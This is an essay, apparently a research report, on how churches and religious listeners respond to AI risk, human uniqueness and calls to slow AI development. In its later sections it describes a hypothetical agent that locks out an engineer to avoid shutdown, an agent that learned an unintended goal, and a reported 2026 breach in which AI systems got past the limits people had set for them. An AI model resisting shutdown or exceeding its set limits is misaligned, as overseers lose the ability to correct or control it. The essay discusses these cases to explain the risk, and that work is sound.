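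The largest dataset combined counts of industrial robots in 68 countries with Gallup surveys that asked about two million people whether religion was an important part of their daily lives. Between 2006 and 2019, religiosity fell by about 3% per decade in countries with many robots and hardly changed in those with few. A comparison of 110 American metropolitan areas, with data from more than a million people, found a decline of similar size where robot numbers grew fastest. These findings may not apply to chatbots that answer questions about forgiveness, which are very different from factory robots.

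The New Zealand study followed the beliefs and jobs of tens of thousands of individuals from 2009 to 2020. People whose jobs involved AI one standard deviation more than average had 45% lower odds of believing in God. This figure compares different people, and sceptics may choose different careers. Among the 5,542 people who answered at least six rounds of the survey, the difference between people was only 7%, and when the same person's exposure rose, the odds of belief were only about 2% lower. The study also measured exposure crudely, by the importance of programming in a person's occupation, and many programmers in those years did not work on AI.

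Comparing people with themselves over time rules out fixed differences such as upbringing, but not changes that affect both work and faith. A person might move to a city, take a programming job and stop going to church within the same two years.

An experiment avoids this problem. Researchers randomly assigned 1,371 people to read about either three advances in AI or three topics in other sciences. Those who read about AI reported 0.71 points less religious conviction on a seven-point scale than those who read about other sciences, and the gap was 1.05 points among religious people. But the researchers measured conviction by asking whether the reading had strengthened it or made participants feel closer to God. One of the science passages explained photosynthesis, which might well make a believer feel closer to God. Every participant read about either AI or another science, so the gap could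 be due to reading about nature raising conviction as much as to reading about AI lowering it.

*Exposure to automation explains religious declines* also suggested that religion might last as a source of moral guidance, because people generally dislike machines making moral decisions. The believers in the studies by Zheng and colleagues make that seem less likely. But people who ask a chatbot for advice still make the decision themselves, and neither study followed such people to see whether their faith weakened.

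### Two ways to hear a call for humility

Warnings about AI often appeal to humility before God. A preacher might say that human beings are small and fallible to argue that nobody should trust a few executives to build something more capable than any person. But a listener who agrees that human judgement is poor could take that as a reason to consult AI.

A reminder of human weakness suggests that AI is flawed too to listeners who see it as the work of fallible people, but it makes AI look better by comparison to those who see it as free of that weakness. The failed replications suggest that reminders of God rarely push people towards AI in this second way. None of these experiments tested whether humility lowers trust in AI companies, so that hoped-for effect has no better support.

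A speaker can reduce the ambiguity by saying whose limits are at issue. An invented example:

> Only God knows everything. The people who build AI do not, and neither does anything they build.

Testing this would require at least three questions, because the existing studies measure different things. A person could choose a film on an AI's recommendation and ask a chatbot how to forgive a brother every week, and still believe that a future system could escape human control. Researchers could show churchgoers either this message or a general one about human smallness, then ask how much they trust AI companies, how willing they are to take a chatbot's advice, and how likely they think a loss of control is. If trust in the companies fell while trust in the chatbot rose, the audience would have taken the warning as a reason to rely on the product.

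## What churches and religious leaders have said about AI

Barna found that a third of practising Christians want their pastors' guidance on AI, but few pastors feel able to give it. Official Catholic and evangelical texts on AI are available, though most predate the AI companies' calls for a slowdown. Their writers broadly agree that AI is a human product and that people are responsible for what it does. They disagree about how much weight to give the risk of catastrophe and about whether AI development should slow down.

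### The main texts

The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025) is a 117-paragraph note on how AI differs from human intelligence. Two Vatican departments wrote it, mainly for parents, teachers, pastors and bishops, and Pope Francis approved it. *Magnifica Humanitas*, which Pope Leo XIV issued in May 2026, carries more weight with Catholics because it is the pope's own teaching.

No evangelical leader can speak for all evangelicals, so the authority of an evangelical text depends on who signs it or votes for it. In 2019 the Ethics & Religious Liberty Commission (ERLC), the public-policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention, published a statement of principles on AI. About 65 evangelical leaders initially endorsed it, according to Christianity Today (2019), including the convention's president, J. D. Greear, and the theologian Wayne Grudem. Each of the statement's 12 articles includes something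 the signers affirm and something they deny. *The Work of Our Hands*, a later ERLC guide for churches, reprints the whole statement.

Delegates to the Southern Baptist Convention's 2023 annual meeting passed a resolution, *On Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies*, which the convention's Ethics & Religious Liberty Commission describes as the first statement on AI by a denomination. Such resolutions record the opinion of the delegates who vote and do not bind local churches.

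An open letter to President Trump followed on 21 May 2025. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, hosts it on its website as *Christianity in the Age of AI* (2025). The ministers Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez head the list of signers, and Time's *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate* notes that both had earlier ties to Trump. Most of the other signers with a stated church role are evangelicals, but the group also includes a Latter-day Saint and a retired Church of England vicar.

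None of these texts represents the views of Black Protestant, Orthodox, Jewish or Muslim bodies. A bishop's argument from Catholic teaching has no special authority for most of these groups, even though pollsters may group them all as "religious".

### What kind of thing AI is

The Vatican says that AI performs tasks but does not think, because intelligence involves more than producing the right outputs. Engineers call a machine intelligent if it gives the right kind of answer, however it gets there. The Turing test, which a machine passes if people can't tell its behaviour from a human's, rests on the same idea. In Catholic tradition, intelligence belongs to the whole person. It includes *ratio*, or step-by-step reasoning, and *intellectus*, a direct grasp of truth, and people exercise both through their bodies and their relationships. The Vatican therefore regards AI as a product of human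 intelligence, not an artificial form of it.

The evangelicals who signed the ERLC statement affirmed that making AI shows the creativity God gave human beings, and that using it well is a way of obeying his command to care for creation. But they denied that AI could ever be a moral agent, because God will judge only humans, for what they do and for what their tools do. In war, for example, they held that the people who deploy an AI system are fully responsible for its actions.

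The Vatican and the ERLC both call AI a tool but deny that it is neutral. The Vatican argues that products reflect the outlook of the people who develop, own and regulate them. The ERLC focuses more on the user, arguing in its guide that technology pushes people towards efficiency and convenience, which are bad goals for things that ought to take time, such as learning to preach.

Calling AI a tool makes it clear who is to blame when something goes wrong, but it can mislead people about control. The Vatican wrote that AI systems "ultimately pursue goals that humans have assigned to them". In the same paragraph, it conceded that people may become less able to control systems as those systems learn more independently. The coin experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe is a counterexample to the claim about goals, since the agent learned a goal that nobody had assigned. The Vatican's account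 of goals leaves out this possibility, which is one of the main reasons people could lose control.

*Magnifica Humanitas* comes closer to the way developers work. Leo describes AI systems as "cultivated" more than "built". Like a gardener choosing seed and soil, developers choose the data and the training method but don't decide every detail of the result. They must test the finished system to find out what it has learned. A preacher can use this metaphor to explain how an AI might acquire a goal nobody wanted, without suggesting that the AI is evil. However, some listeners will take it to mean that AI is alive.

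The Vatican's claim that AI doesn't think also doesn't mean that AI is safe. The agent in the coin experiment didn't need an inner life to go to the wrong place, and a far more capable system wouldn't need one to do harm.

### Extinction, loss of control and other dangers

Of the four main texts that came before the encyclical, only two mention extinction or machines that people cannot control.

| Text | Loss of control | Extinction | Other dangers |
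|---|---|---|---|
| ERLC statement, 2019 | No, but rejects giving AI authority to govern | No | Loss of dignity, bias, misuse of data, unaccountable killing in war |
| Southern Baptist Convention resolution, 2023 | No | No | Dehumanisation, deception, profit at the expense of dignity |
| Vatican note, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Malicious use, concentrated power, falsehood, autonomous weapons, idolatry |
| Future of Life Institute letter, 2025 | Yes | Yes, citing OpenAI's Sam Altman | Malicious use, mass unemployment |

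The Vatican raises the risk of human extinction in its discussion of war. It argues that machines that kill precisely without human involvement are only a small step from machines capable of large-scale destruction. Some AI researchers therefore speak of an "existential risk" to whole regions or to humanity itself, and the Vatican thinks this danger deserves serious attention.

The Vatican's argument ties the danger of extinction to weapons, whereas in the usual argument for loss of control, the system need not be a weapon. A ban on killer robots would remove only part of the danger, though a Catholic who knew only the Vatican's argument might conclude that it would remove all of it.

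Although the Vatican warns about risks from AI itself, it calls them "theoretical" and treats misuse by malicious people as more immediate. It reasons that nobody can predict what AI will do, while there is already a record of what people have done. Many Americans seem to agree, since more people in the Quinnipiac poll worried about human misuse than about AI agents acting on their own.

The Vatican's ranking was reasonable in January 2025, but "theoretical" is no longer quite accurate. In the Hugging Face breach of 2026, AI systems actually got past the limits people had set for them, though the breach came nowhere near threatening humanity.

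Evangelicals interpreted the events of 2026 in different ways. In Britain, John Wyatt dismissed talk of extinction, but not of catastrophic damage to computer systems. In the United States, Russell Moore suggested in his title that the executives warning about AI might be right. These positions can overlap, because a person can doubt that AI will kill everyone and still want companies to treat loss of control as an emergency.

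#### Handing over power and losing it

More than three years before the release of ChatGPT, the ERLC statement predicted that AI would "far surpass many human abilities". It also said that no one should ever give even a highly advanced AI the authority to govern, because God has granted that authority to human beings alone. Yet half of the evangelicals in Rasmussen's poll of voters under 40 said they would let an AI system control most public policy. Careless answers may account for part of that figure, but it is still a reason not to assume that churchgoers know what their leaders have signed.

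The rule against AI government applies to people who might hand power over. Loss of control is a different problem, in which an AI system gains power that nobody meant to give it. A speaker can connect the two, but has to supply a step that is missing from the statement:

1. God has entrusted government to human beings, so people should not give it to a machine.
2. If giving it away is wrong, taking a serious risk of losing it is also wrong.
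3. Some experts believe that building superintelligence now would carry such a risk.

The second step is plausible, because most people who think it wrong to give away something entrusted to them also think it wrong to be reckless with it. A sceptic will attack the third step. Scripture cannot settle it, so someone has to show the congregation evidence about AI.

Both Southern Baptist texts also contain a reason for calm. The 2019 signers wrote that Christians must not fear any technological development, because nothing people create can defeat God's plan or replace human beings as his image bearers. The 2023 delegates affirmed that God will bring the world to its end in his own time and way. A reader could take these lines as a promise that AI cannot wipe out humanity, or only as a promise that God's purposes will survive whatever people do, which leaves room for terrible harm. Southern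 Baptists may therefore feel that an alarming speaker lacks faith. A call for care may work better, since the same delegates who rejected fear asked leaders to handle AI with "the utmost care and discernment".

The Future of Life Institute letter comes closest to a secular warning about catastrophe. Its signers told Trump that AI developers should build tools that cure diseases but not "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control". As evidence of the danger, they cited warnings from hundreds of researchers and industry leaders, along with Elon Musk and Sam Altman, rather than the Bible. The argument is therefore only as strong as the audience's trust in those people, and relying on executives who were building the technology was risky.

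#### Power, truth and idols

The Vatican devotes much more space to dangers that could arise when AI works as its makers intended. A few companies control most of the main AI applications, and nobody can fully oversee the vast datasets behind them. The Vatican fears that a company could exploit this to steer public opinion, and that no one would be clearly accountable. It also warns that as faked images and videos spread, people will stop trusting what they see and each group will settle on its own "facts". On privacy, it opposes scoring people by their past behaviour, partly because this denies them the chance to change.

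The Vatican's most distinctive worry about AI is idolatry. AI may be more tempting to people searching for meaning than the idols in Psalm 115, which have mouths but cannot speak, because AI can at least appear to speak. But AI is a human product, so in the Vatican's account, people who turn to it as something greater than humanity are really worshipping humanity, and they end up enslaved to their own work.

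Most practising Christians in Barna's survey already share this concern. But the language is easy to misunderstand, because people can be enslaved to a machine even if it obeys them perfectly. A congregation that hears "we are losing control to AI" in a sermon may think of a teenager who can't put down a chatbot, when the preacher means a system that its makers can't shut down.

The advice available to pastors could strengthen that impression. The ERLC's *The Work of Our Hands* covers practical situations, including a church planter with little time to write sermons, students who have never written an essay without AI, and a lonely boy who is attached to a chatbot and discusses self-harm with it. These problems are pressing, and a pastor is far more likely to encounter them than to meet an AI researcher. But a church that learns about AI through them will come to think of it as a matter of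 honesty, work and family life.

### Who should act

Catholic teaching on who should act relies on subsidiarity, the principle that larger bodies should leave to smaller ones whatever the smaller ones can do well, and help where they can't. The Vatican applies this to AI by giving tasks to everyone from individual users and families to companies, governments and international organisations. Parents can decide whether their child uses a chatbot, but families and parishes can't inspect AI laboratories. Preventing people from losing control of AI would therefore fall to governments and, since AI systems can cross borders, to international bodies.

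The Vatican says responsibility is hard to assign because even experts struggle to trace how a large AI system reached a result, and harm may appear only years later. It therefore wants accountability at every stage, from design to use, with a human ultimately responsible for each decision made with AI's help.

A dispute at Google led Southern Baptists to take up the issue of AI. In 2018, employees objected to the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to search drone footage for possible targets. Google dropped the contract and published principles for its AI work. In an essay on the 2019 statement, the ERLC argued that those principles lacked moral clarity and that companies and governments are not the ultimate authority on human dignity. It also admitted that churches had spoken too late about race, abortion and sexuality, and wanted them to speak early about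 AI.

The statement's signers wanted the public to have a say in AI policy rather than leaving the rules to developers or governments. Four years later, the Southern Baptist Convention was more willing to involve the state, and called on government leaders to regulate AI and use it carefully. Neither text offers regulators much practical guidance. The principle that "human dignity must be central" rules out some uses of AI, but an official could not use it to decide how much testing a powerful new system needs before release.

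The signers of the Future of Life Institute letter asked Trump to set up an advisory council, or use an existing body, and to include believers, ethicists and others whose main concern is not commercial. Such a council might notice a danger that companies have reason to play down, but advice alone would not stop a company from building the uncontrollable machines the signers opposed.

A month later, other faith leaders in the working group Logos & Sofia (2025) wrote to the leaders of both houses of Congress to oppose a proposed moratorium on state regulation of AI. The moratorium would have paused state laws about AI, not AI itself. In *Faith Leaders Oppose Federal Moratorium on Artificial Intelligence*, the National Association of Evangelicals also asked lawmakers not to make broadband access depend on states leaving AI unregulated. It argued that people, not machines, bear God's image and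 that technology must serve their dignity, and it said consent, truth, work and justice were among the matters at stake.

Mainline Protestants have considered regulation too. *Support Regulations on Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is a resolution that one member proposed, with two endorsers, for that year's General Convention of the Episcopal Church. The church's archives list its final status as "Not Yet Finalized", so it is evidence of what some Episcopalians wanted rather than of a church decision.

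AI researchers use "alignment" for the effort to make a system's goals and behaviour match human values. In *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo objects to alignment in which a few people choose those values for everyone else. Engineers usually worry that alignment will fail, but Leo's objection could apply even to a system that did exactly what its makers wanted.

A Catholic audience told that the answer to AI risk is more alignment research is likely to ask, "Aligned with whom?" The question is fair, but a good answer would not replace the technical work. Even if every nation voted on the values an AI should have, developers would still need to know how to make the system follow them.

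### Whether to slow down

Over about 16 months, Catholic leaders moved towards supporting slower AI development. In January 2025 the Vatican encouraged scientific progress and made its firmest demands about weapons. It repeated Pope Francis's call to ban the use of lethal autonomous weapons, and wanted a clear stand against all applications that inherently threaten human life. Neither demand limited how fast a company could develop general-purpose AI.

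In his May 2026 encyclical, Pope Leo argued for a slower pace of AI development. When the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown that September, the two Catholic specialists whom Gina Christian interviewed welcomed it, in line with Leo's position. Catholics who support a slowdown can now cite the encyclical, though it does not commit them to any particular plan, such as the proposed ban on superintelligence that Leo's adviser Paolo Benanti signed in autumn 2025.

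Leo also calls on people to "disarm" AI. This is harder to turn into policy than a slower pace, because most AI systems are not weapons and the same model can help a doctor or an attacker. A ban on autonomous weapons, which the Vatican has demanded, would be one concrete place to start.

The evangelical letter to Trump, by contrast, calls for the AI revolution to accelerate responsibly rather than slow down, and says the United States must win the AI race. It also says that victory must not come at any cost, and it rules out smarter-than-human machines beyond anyone's control. These positions are consistent if winning means having the best medical and industrial tools, but they conflict if it means being the first to build superintelligence, because a country determined to be first has a strong reason to go ahead before anyone knows how to control the result. The Future of Life Institute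 letter contains no rule for that case.

Five months after the letter, Johnnie Moore signed the statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, which suggests how he would resolve the conflict. He could sign without changing his mind, because someone can want faster progress on most AI and none on superintelligence. For a speaker addressing conservative evangelicals, a ban limited to superintelligence is probably the easiest version of the request to defend, since it doesn't ask them to oppose innovation or American leadership.

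A different evangelical argument is that Christians should help build AI. Its proponents reason roughly that human creativity comes from God, and the signers of the 2019 statement held that people should use it to develop technology that relieves suffering. Proponents also argue that technology shapes its users, so if Christians stay away, others will decide what it teaches and churches will be left to deal with the effects. The Southern Baptist Convention therefore resolved to "proactively engage and shape" AI instead of responding only after the harm.

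This argument works well for a hospital system or a children's chatbot, where a conscientious engineer can make the product better. It is weaker for superintelligence. One more Christian in a laboratory may improve its decisions, but also speeds up its work and can't remove the pressure from competitors. The argument also doesn't count against a slowdown, since people who want to shape a technology before it changes everyone's lives have good reason to want more time.

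In *The Work of Our Hands*, the ERLC urges Christians to "slow down" and consider what a tool does to them before they adopt it. This advice is about using AI, and a pastor could follow it without having any opinion on whether OpenAI should delay its next model.

The Southern Baptist Convention's *Proposed Resolutions* (2026) cover 11 subjects, from assisted suicide to immigration, but none is about AI. The closest is about online church, and declares that taking part digitally is no substitute for meeting in person. According to Baptist Message's *Messengers adopt 2026 SBC resolutions* (2026), delegates adopted 11 resolutions on the first day of the annual meeting.

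Timing is a likelier explanation for this than the lack of a suitable idea, since six of the 11 proposals appeal to the image of God. The delegates met in June, before the heads of AI companies asked for a slowdown, and their next annual meeting is in 2027.

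## Messages about human uniqueness

Southern Baptists already appeal to the image of God on many other subjects, so a speaker who uses the idea to argue for limits on AI will be on familiar ground with many evangelicals. The argument has four steps:

1. God made human beings in his own image.
2. Machines are human products and do not bear that image.
3. Some roles and powers, such as governing, sentencing and deciding to kill, belong only to those who bear it.
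4. People should therefore keep those roles and powers for themselves.

Most believers will accept the first two steps. The third is harder to accept because it treats the image of God as a qualification for holding power. Whether it is one depends on what the image consists of, which readers of Genesis have never agreed on.

### Three readings of the image

The oldest Christian answer is that the image of God is a capacity, usually reason. Herzfeld's *Theology and Technology* cites a historical survey by David Cairns, who found this view in every Christian writer up to Thomas Aquinas in the thirteenth century. The view draws partly on Aristotle, who thought that reason separates humans from animals. On this reading, a judge must be human because judging takes reason and only humans have it, but a machine that reasoned as well as a human judge would seem to be equally qualified.

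Twentieth-century biblical scholars paid more attention to the next part of the passage, in which God gives human beings dominion over the earth. Gerhard von Rad compared humans to the statues that ancient kings put up in provinces they did not visit, as a sign of their claim to rule. On this reading, being made in God's image means having the task of representing God. An AI could help with that task, but humans would still be God's representatives.

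This reading gives the third step its best support, because holding an office depends on being appointed to it, not on being the cleverest. But the other side can use it too. The theologian Philip Hefner calls humans "created co-creators", who further God's purposes by inventing things such as vaccines, and the head of an AI company could say the same about AI. Representatives can also delegate, so a conscientious steward might well let an AI system manage a water supply if it did so better than any official. The task reading rules out giving up the office altogether, but it leaves a lot of room to disagree about how much of the work to hand over.

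The Swiss Protestant theologian Karl Barth understood the image of God as relationship. In Genesis, God says "Let *us* make man" and then creates people as male and female. Barth took this to mean that God exists in relationship, and that human beings reflect him in their relationships with him and with each other. On this reading, the obvious danger of AI is that people will settle for it as a substitute for one another. This concern suits a sermon about chatbot companions but has little bearing on an AI system that disables a power grid.

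Engineers have tried to reproduce all three in machines, one after another. According to Herzfeld, the first AI researchers tried to reproduce rational thought as a set of symbols and rules. By the 1980s they were building machines for particular tasks, including rovers that act as our representatives on Mars. Later came robot receptionists and voice assistants, which have to deal with people. A speaker who defines the image of God by what machines can't do will therefore struggle to defend that definition on any of the three readings. Believers can still defend the task and relationship readings by saying that God appointed human beings and addresses them, whatever a machine can do.

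### When machines acquire the capacity

The capacity reading has no such defense. Reason worked well as a dividing line when humans were compared only with animals, and even after computers mastered chess, a preacher could say that they merely calculated, while real insight was human. That claim is now very hard to defend. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open problem about the limits of efficient computation. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859, followed in November and was also produced with AI.

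One reply to advances in AI is that it still doesn't really reason. The Vatican's distinction between step-by-step reasoning and a direct grasp of truth allows Catholics to say that a system can prove a theorem without understanding it. This position is consistent, but nobody can check it by observing the system, so it will persuade few people who don't already accept the tradition behind it. It can also sound like an excuse. Stanford researcher Benoît Monin noticed that people dismissed each advance as mere mimicry and pattern matching, although humans learn by imitation too (Simmons, 2023, *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI*).

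Another reply is to base human uniqueness on some other trait, and people seem to do this without prompting from theologians. Monin and his colleague Erik Santoro asked 200 people how capable humans and AI were of 20 things. Respondents saw only a small gap on ten of them, including using logic, using language and remembering. They rated humans as far more capable of the other ten, which included having a sense of humour, feeling love, being moral and being spiritual.

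Santoro and Monin then gave about 800 people an article to read, either on the AI revolution or on the remarkable attributes of trees, and asked how essential each trait was to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctively human traits as more essential. The researchers named this the AI effect, and they found it even when they told people only that AI was improving. Ratings of logic and the other traits people share with AI did not fall, though the researchers had expected them to.

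A congregation that has just heard about AI's achievements may be more willing than usual to agree that love, conscience and worship are what make us human. But these are capacities, and chatbots already imitate some of them convincingly. A speaker who bases human worth on them is assuming that the imitations will never be good enough to cause doubt. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Santoro and Monin wondered whether people would keep finding new distinctions or simply get used to AI. They also asked whether people who now use these tools routinely still feel threatened by them. Their experiments can't be used to answer that, because they date from before the summer of 2023. They also don't show that people who come to value love and morality more want to restrict AI.

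Contact with AI can also have the opposite result. *AI-induced dehumanization* reports that when machines displayed social and emotional skills, people credited them with humanlike minds, then saw other people, such as employees, as less human and treated them worse. The effect was weaker when a machine had abilities no human could have. If that finding carries over to today's systems, a friendly companion chatbot might weaken people's sense that humans are different, while an AI that proves theorems beyond any mathematician might strengthen it. Herzfeld quotes a similar worry from the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, that a machine may seem intelligent because we have lowered our standards.

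### Dignity that depends on no ability

The capacity reading had a serious problem long before computers. Newborn babies can't reason, and neither can many people with advanced dementia. If human worth comes from reason, they have less worth than a healthy adult, and conceivably less than a machine, a conclusion few churches would accept.

In paragraphs 50 to 53 and 99 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo says that human dignity does not depend on any ability, so nobody can lose it through illness or because a machine outperforms them. He also says that AI lacks experience and conscience.

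These claims are open to different objections. Nothing an AI does could refute the claim about dignity. An atheist may reject Leo's religious reasons for it, but not because an AI has produced a mathematical proof. The claim about experience and conscience is partly about what machines are like, so someone might one day dispute it with evidence, but human beings would have no less dignity even if that person turned out to be right.

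The belief that people have equal dignity doesn't by itself settle who should hold power. A person could believe that every prisoner has infinite worth and still want an AI to set the sentences, because it might be fairer than a tired judge. To argue against this, a speaker needs Leo's other claim. The speaker could then say that whoever sends a man to prison ought to have some idea of what losing ten years is like and be able to answer for the decision. A system with no experience or conscience can't do either, the argument goes, even if its sentences match those of the best judges. Herzfeld notes that AI already plays a part in deciding who gets parole.

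In the May 2024 survey behind *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, most of the 825 Americans thought that AI would need subjective experience (perceiving and feeling things from its own point of view) to perform at a human level as a judge, a therapist or an author of complex books. Among the 582 AI researchers surveyed, no majority held this view for any of the tasks.

The belief that an AI without feelings can't judge well is a prediction about performance, so a speaker shouldn't lean on it too heavily. If such an AI writes excellent judgments, people who relied on the prediction will lose their reason for keeping it out of court. That result wouldn't undermine the objection that a defendant is owed a judge who can answer for the verdict.

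### Does "machines cannot think" make AI sound safe?

Telling people that machines can't think gives them a reason to refuse machines authority, but it may also reassure them. A listener may conclude that a machine that can't think can't want anything, and so would have no reason to turn on the people who made it.

When theologians deny that machines think, they usually mean that a machine has no inner life or understanding. But a listener may take this to mean that it can't plan or solve problems, which is false. The argument about loss of control depends only on machines' ability to plan and solve problems.

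An AI agent with access to a company's servers might have the job of keeping the company's website running. It compares possible actions and chooses whichever is most likely to keep the site up. If an engineer decides to switch the agent off for repairs, the agent calculates that a shutdown makes the site less likely to stay up, so locking the engineer out scores well. The agent may do so unless its developers have managed to train it not to do such things.

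This can happen whether or not the agent feels anything, such as fear of death or resentment towards the engineer. It has a goal only in the sense that a chess program has the goal of checkmate, meaning that its behaviour steers towards a particular result. It is dangerous because it is good at steering and has access to the servers.

*Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (2026) makes a more careful version of the reassuring argument. It proposes building AI that is provably not conscious, partly to reduce the risk to humanity. An AI that believed it was conscious might conclude that its welfare mattered more than ours, and that favouring AI was morally right even if it meant killing everyone. An AI with good reason to believe that it felt nothing would not have this justification for resisting people.

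That would remove one possible motive. But it depends on what the AI believes about itself, so it would not help with the website agent, which never considers its own welfare. It also requires a proof that nobody can yet give for the systems people use today. *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks* acknowledges that alignment and safety problems would remain.

*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025) offers the closest evidence on whether ordinary listeners find unfeeling machines reassuring. It reports four preregistered experiments with 2,702 American adults. Participants read about Corion, an imaginary office assistant. Some descriptions said Corion was autonomous, for example that it could turn itself on and change its own goals, and others said it couldn't. The descriptions also varied in whether Corion was sentient, with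 moods and sensations, or felt nothing. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how harmful they thought robots and AIs might be to people, including future generations.

| Experiment | Participants | Did autonomy raise perceived harm? | Did sentience raise perceived harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | Yes | Not tested |
| 2 | 256 | Not tested | Yes |
| 3 | 741 | Yes | No |
| 4 | 1,451 | Yes | No |

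The second experiment should worry preachers. Participants read either that Corion had feelings or that it had none, but nothing about whether it could act on its own. Those who read that it had none rated AI about half a point less harmful than the others did, and rated Corion's autonomy about 37 points lower out of 100. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that people who hear that an AI has feelings assume it also has a will of its own. If so, people who hear only that an AI feels nothing may assume it just does as it is told. However, the experiment had no comparison group that read nothing about feelings, so the half-point gap could come entirely from the sentient Corion alarming people.

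In the third and fourth experiments, participants learned about both traits, and Corion's feelings then made no clear difference to how harmful people thought AI was. This suggests a simple remedy, which is to deny that AI has an inner life and say in the next breath that it can act on its own. An invented example:

> A machine cannot love you or answer to God for what it does. It can still make plans and carry them out, and some may be plans that nobody wanted.

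The remedy may not achieve much. In the largest experiment, autonomy accounted for only about 0.3% of the variation in perceived harm, and the version of Corion with neither trait was not clearly the least threatening. Autonomy also had no effect on support for banning advanced AI in any of the three experiments that tested it. The participants leaned liberal, and they read about one imaginary assistant rather than hearing someone they trusted talk about superintelligence.

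*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* contains some encouraging evidence that people can distinguish ability from feeling. In 2024, 59% of the public thought AI probably already had intelligence, defined as the ability to achieve goals in a wide variety of environments. Only 5% thought it probably had emotions, so most people already believed in something like the website agent.

On the other hand, 59% agreed that AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than those without it, and only 14% disagreed. Among AI researchers, 46% agreed and 25% disagreed. People who agreed may still consider AI without subjective experience dangerous. But telling them that AI has no inner life would remove one reason for their fear, so a speaker who does this should be ready to explain what dangers remain.

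### Religious listeners and machines with minds

If believers dislike AI because it intrudes on what makes humans special, the most devout should be especially disturbed by a machine that seems to have a mind. *God or the Machine?* measured belief that humans are made in God's image as a possible explanation for religious unease about AI, but its conclusion stressed other factors. *Aversion against machines with complex mental abilities* (Grundke, Appel and Stein, 2024) tested the idea more directly with a robot called Ellix.

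In the first experiment, 391 people, mostly young Germans, read either that Ellix could think and feel or that it was a simple tool that followed instructions. They then rated how uneasy, unnerved and creeped out they felt. The second experiment repeated this with 617 Americans. Beforehand, everyone answered 12 questions on monotheistic religiosity, such as whether God has given humanity an unfailing guide to salvation that people must follow completely.

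Participants in both countries found the robot with a mind much eerier than the robot that was a tool. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average ratings were 3.38 and 1.91 in the German experiment, and 3.78 and 2.40 in the American one. More religious Germans found both robots somewhat eerier, by 0.28 points for each standard deviation of religiosity. Among Americans, the increase was only 0.06 points.

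The uniqueness argument depends on the gap between the two robots being wider for religious people, but neither experiment found any sign of this. The American estimate is fairly precise. For someone one standard deviation more religious than average, the gap could be up to about 0.2 points wider or 0.4 points narrower (−0.09 ± 1.96 × 0.15), compared with an average gap of 1.37 points. In both experiments, people who already disliked robots did react more strongly to the robot with a mind.

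Neither sample was very devout, with average religiosity of 2.0 out of 7 among the Germans and 2.9 among the Americans, so Grundke and colleagues might have missed a reaction found only among the most committed believers. They also measured creepiness, and someone can find a robot creepy without thinking it dangerous. Even so, the result suggests that a talking machine unsettles people in general rather than believers in particular.

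Religion does seem to matter for views on what governments should do, though the evidence is thin. It comes from *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, which found that more religious members of the public were more likely to support bans on AI with subjective experience, while more religious researchers leaned the other way. Overall, 31% of the public favoured a government ban and 41% opposed one.

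Both religious findings come from exploratory analyses with no correction for the number of tests. The survey tested 14 statements about policy, risks and benefits in two groups, giving 28 possible links with religiosity, of which one or two would be expected to reach the usual threshold by chance. Each person also saw only half of the statements. The result for researchers is less reliable than the other because only 6% of those who received an invitation took part, and they may not be typical.

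If the difference is real, it could be because religious researchers see building minds as part of the creativity God gave them, much as Hefner would, while religious members of the public see it as trespassing. The survey had no question about this. It also didn't find that more religious members of the public differed from others in when they expected AI with subjective experience to arrive, so a belief that it is closer can't easily explain their support for bans.

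These bans would apply only to systems that have experiences, which matters for a speaker who wants support for limits on dangerous AI. They would still allow a system that has no experiences and is very good at getting what it was trained to get.

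## Warnings against playing God

A warning about hubris concerns the people who build AI, so it doesn't depend on whether a machine has an inner life. In its strictest form, the argument has three steps:

1. There is a limit to what human beings may do.
2. People who try to build superintelligence are crossing it.
3. Crossing it is wrong, whatever good may come of it.

The third step separates this argument from an ordinary safety warning. Neither a company's promise to cure cancer nor a researcher's proof that a system is safe can answer it. Someone who accepts the third step has no reason to support lifting the ban proposed in the 2025 statement on superintelligence once the work is safe, because safe work would still cross the line.

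The argument also presumes the limit without showing that it exists. Speakers usually take it from a story that their audience already knows.

### Babel and Frankenstein

In Genesis 11, people who share one language start building a city and a tower that will reach the heavens, to make a name for themselves. God sees that nothing they plan will be impossible for them. He confuses their language and scatters them, and they stop building. Pope Leo opens *Magnifica Humanitas* with this story. Newport's *The Pope vs. Silicon Valley* quotes Leo's plea to "abandon the construction of yet another Tower of Babel".

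Christians who invoke the Tower of Babel to warn about AI differ on what was wrong with building it. According to Axios' *5 ways Pope Leo says AI could warp humanity* (2026), Leo warned that the AI race could become a new Babel that concentrates power, weakens truth and turns people into data points. All of this could happen even if AI did exactly what its owners told it to do. In an interview with The Gospel Coalition, an American evangelical network, a speaker named Sears compared the builders of Babel to technologists who want to copy the human heart, body and soul. He called superintelligence "an attempt to create our own God".

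Neither version includes the danger that people could lose control of AI. A speaker who wants to use Babel to warn of this danger has to add it. A writer for the magazine Premier Christianity did so by describing how an AI without malice might destroy people who got in its way, and then turning to the building of an "AI-God". Other Christians use similar language to set the warning aside. In *Religion And Rogue AI*, the religion blogger religionprof (2026) worried less that AI would "become sentient and rebel" than that people would treat their own handiwork as divine. But an AI system could escape control without being sentient.

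The best-known secular version is Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), in which a scientist brings a creature to life and it turns on him. The creature becomes a murderer because people reject it and Frankenstein won't give it a companion. *Do we need Asimov's Laws?* (2014) points out that a mistake in its making causes the violence in several films, but not in the novel. The novel is therefore at least as good a warning against abandoning what one has made as against making it, though people often take only the second lesson from it. It is a poor guide to loss of control over AI, since an AI agent can lock out an engineer without feeling rejected.

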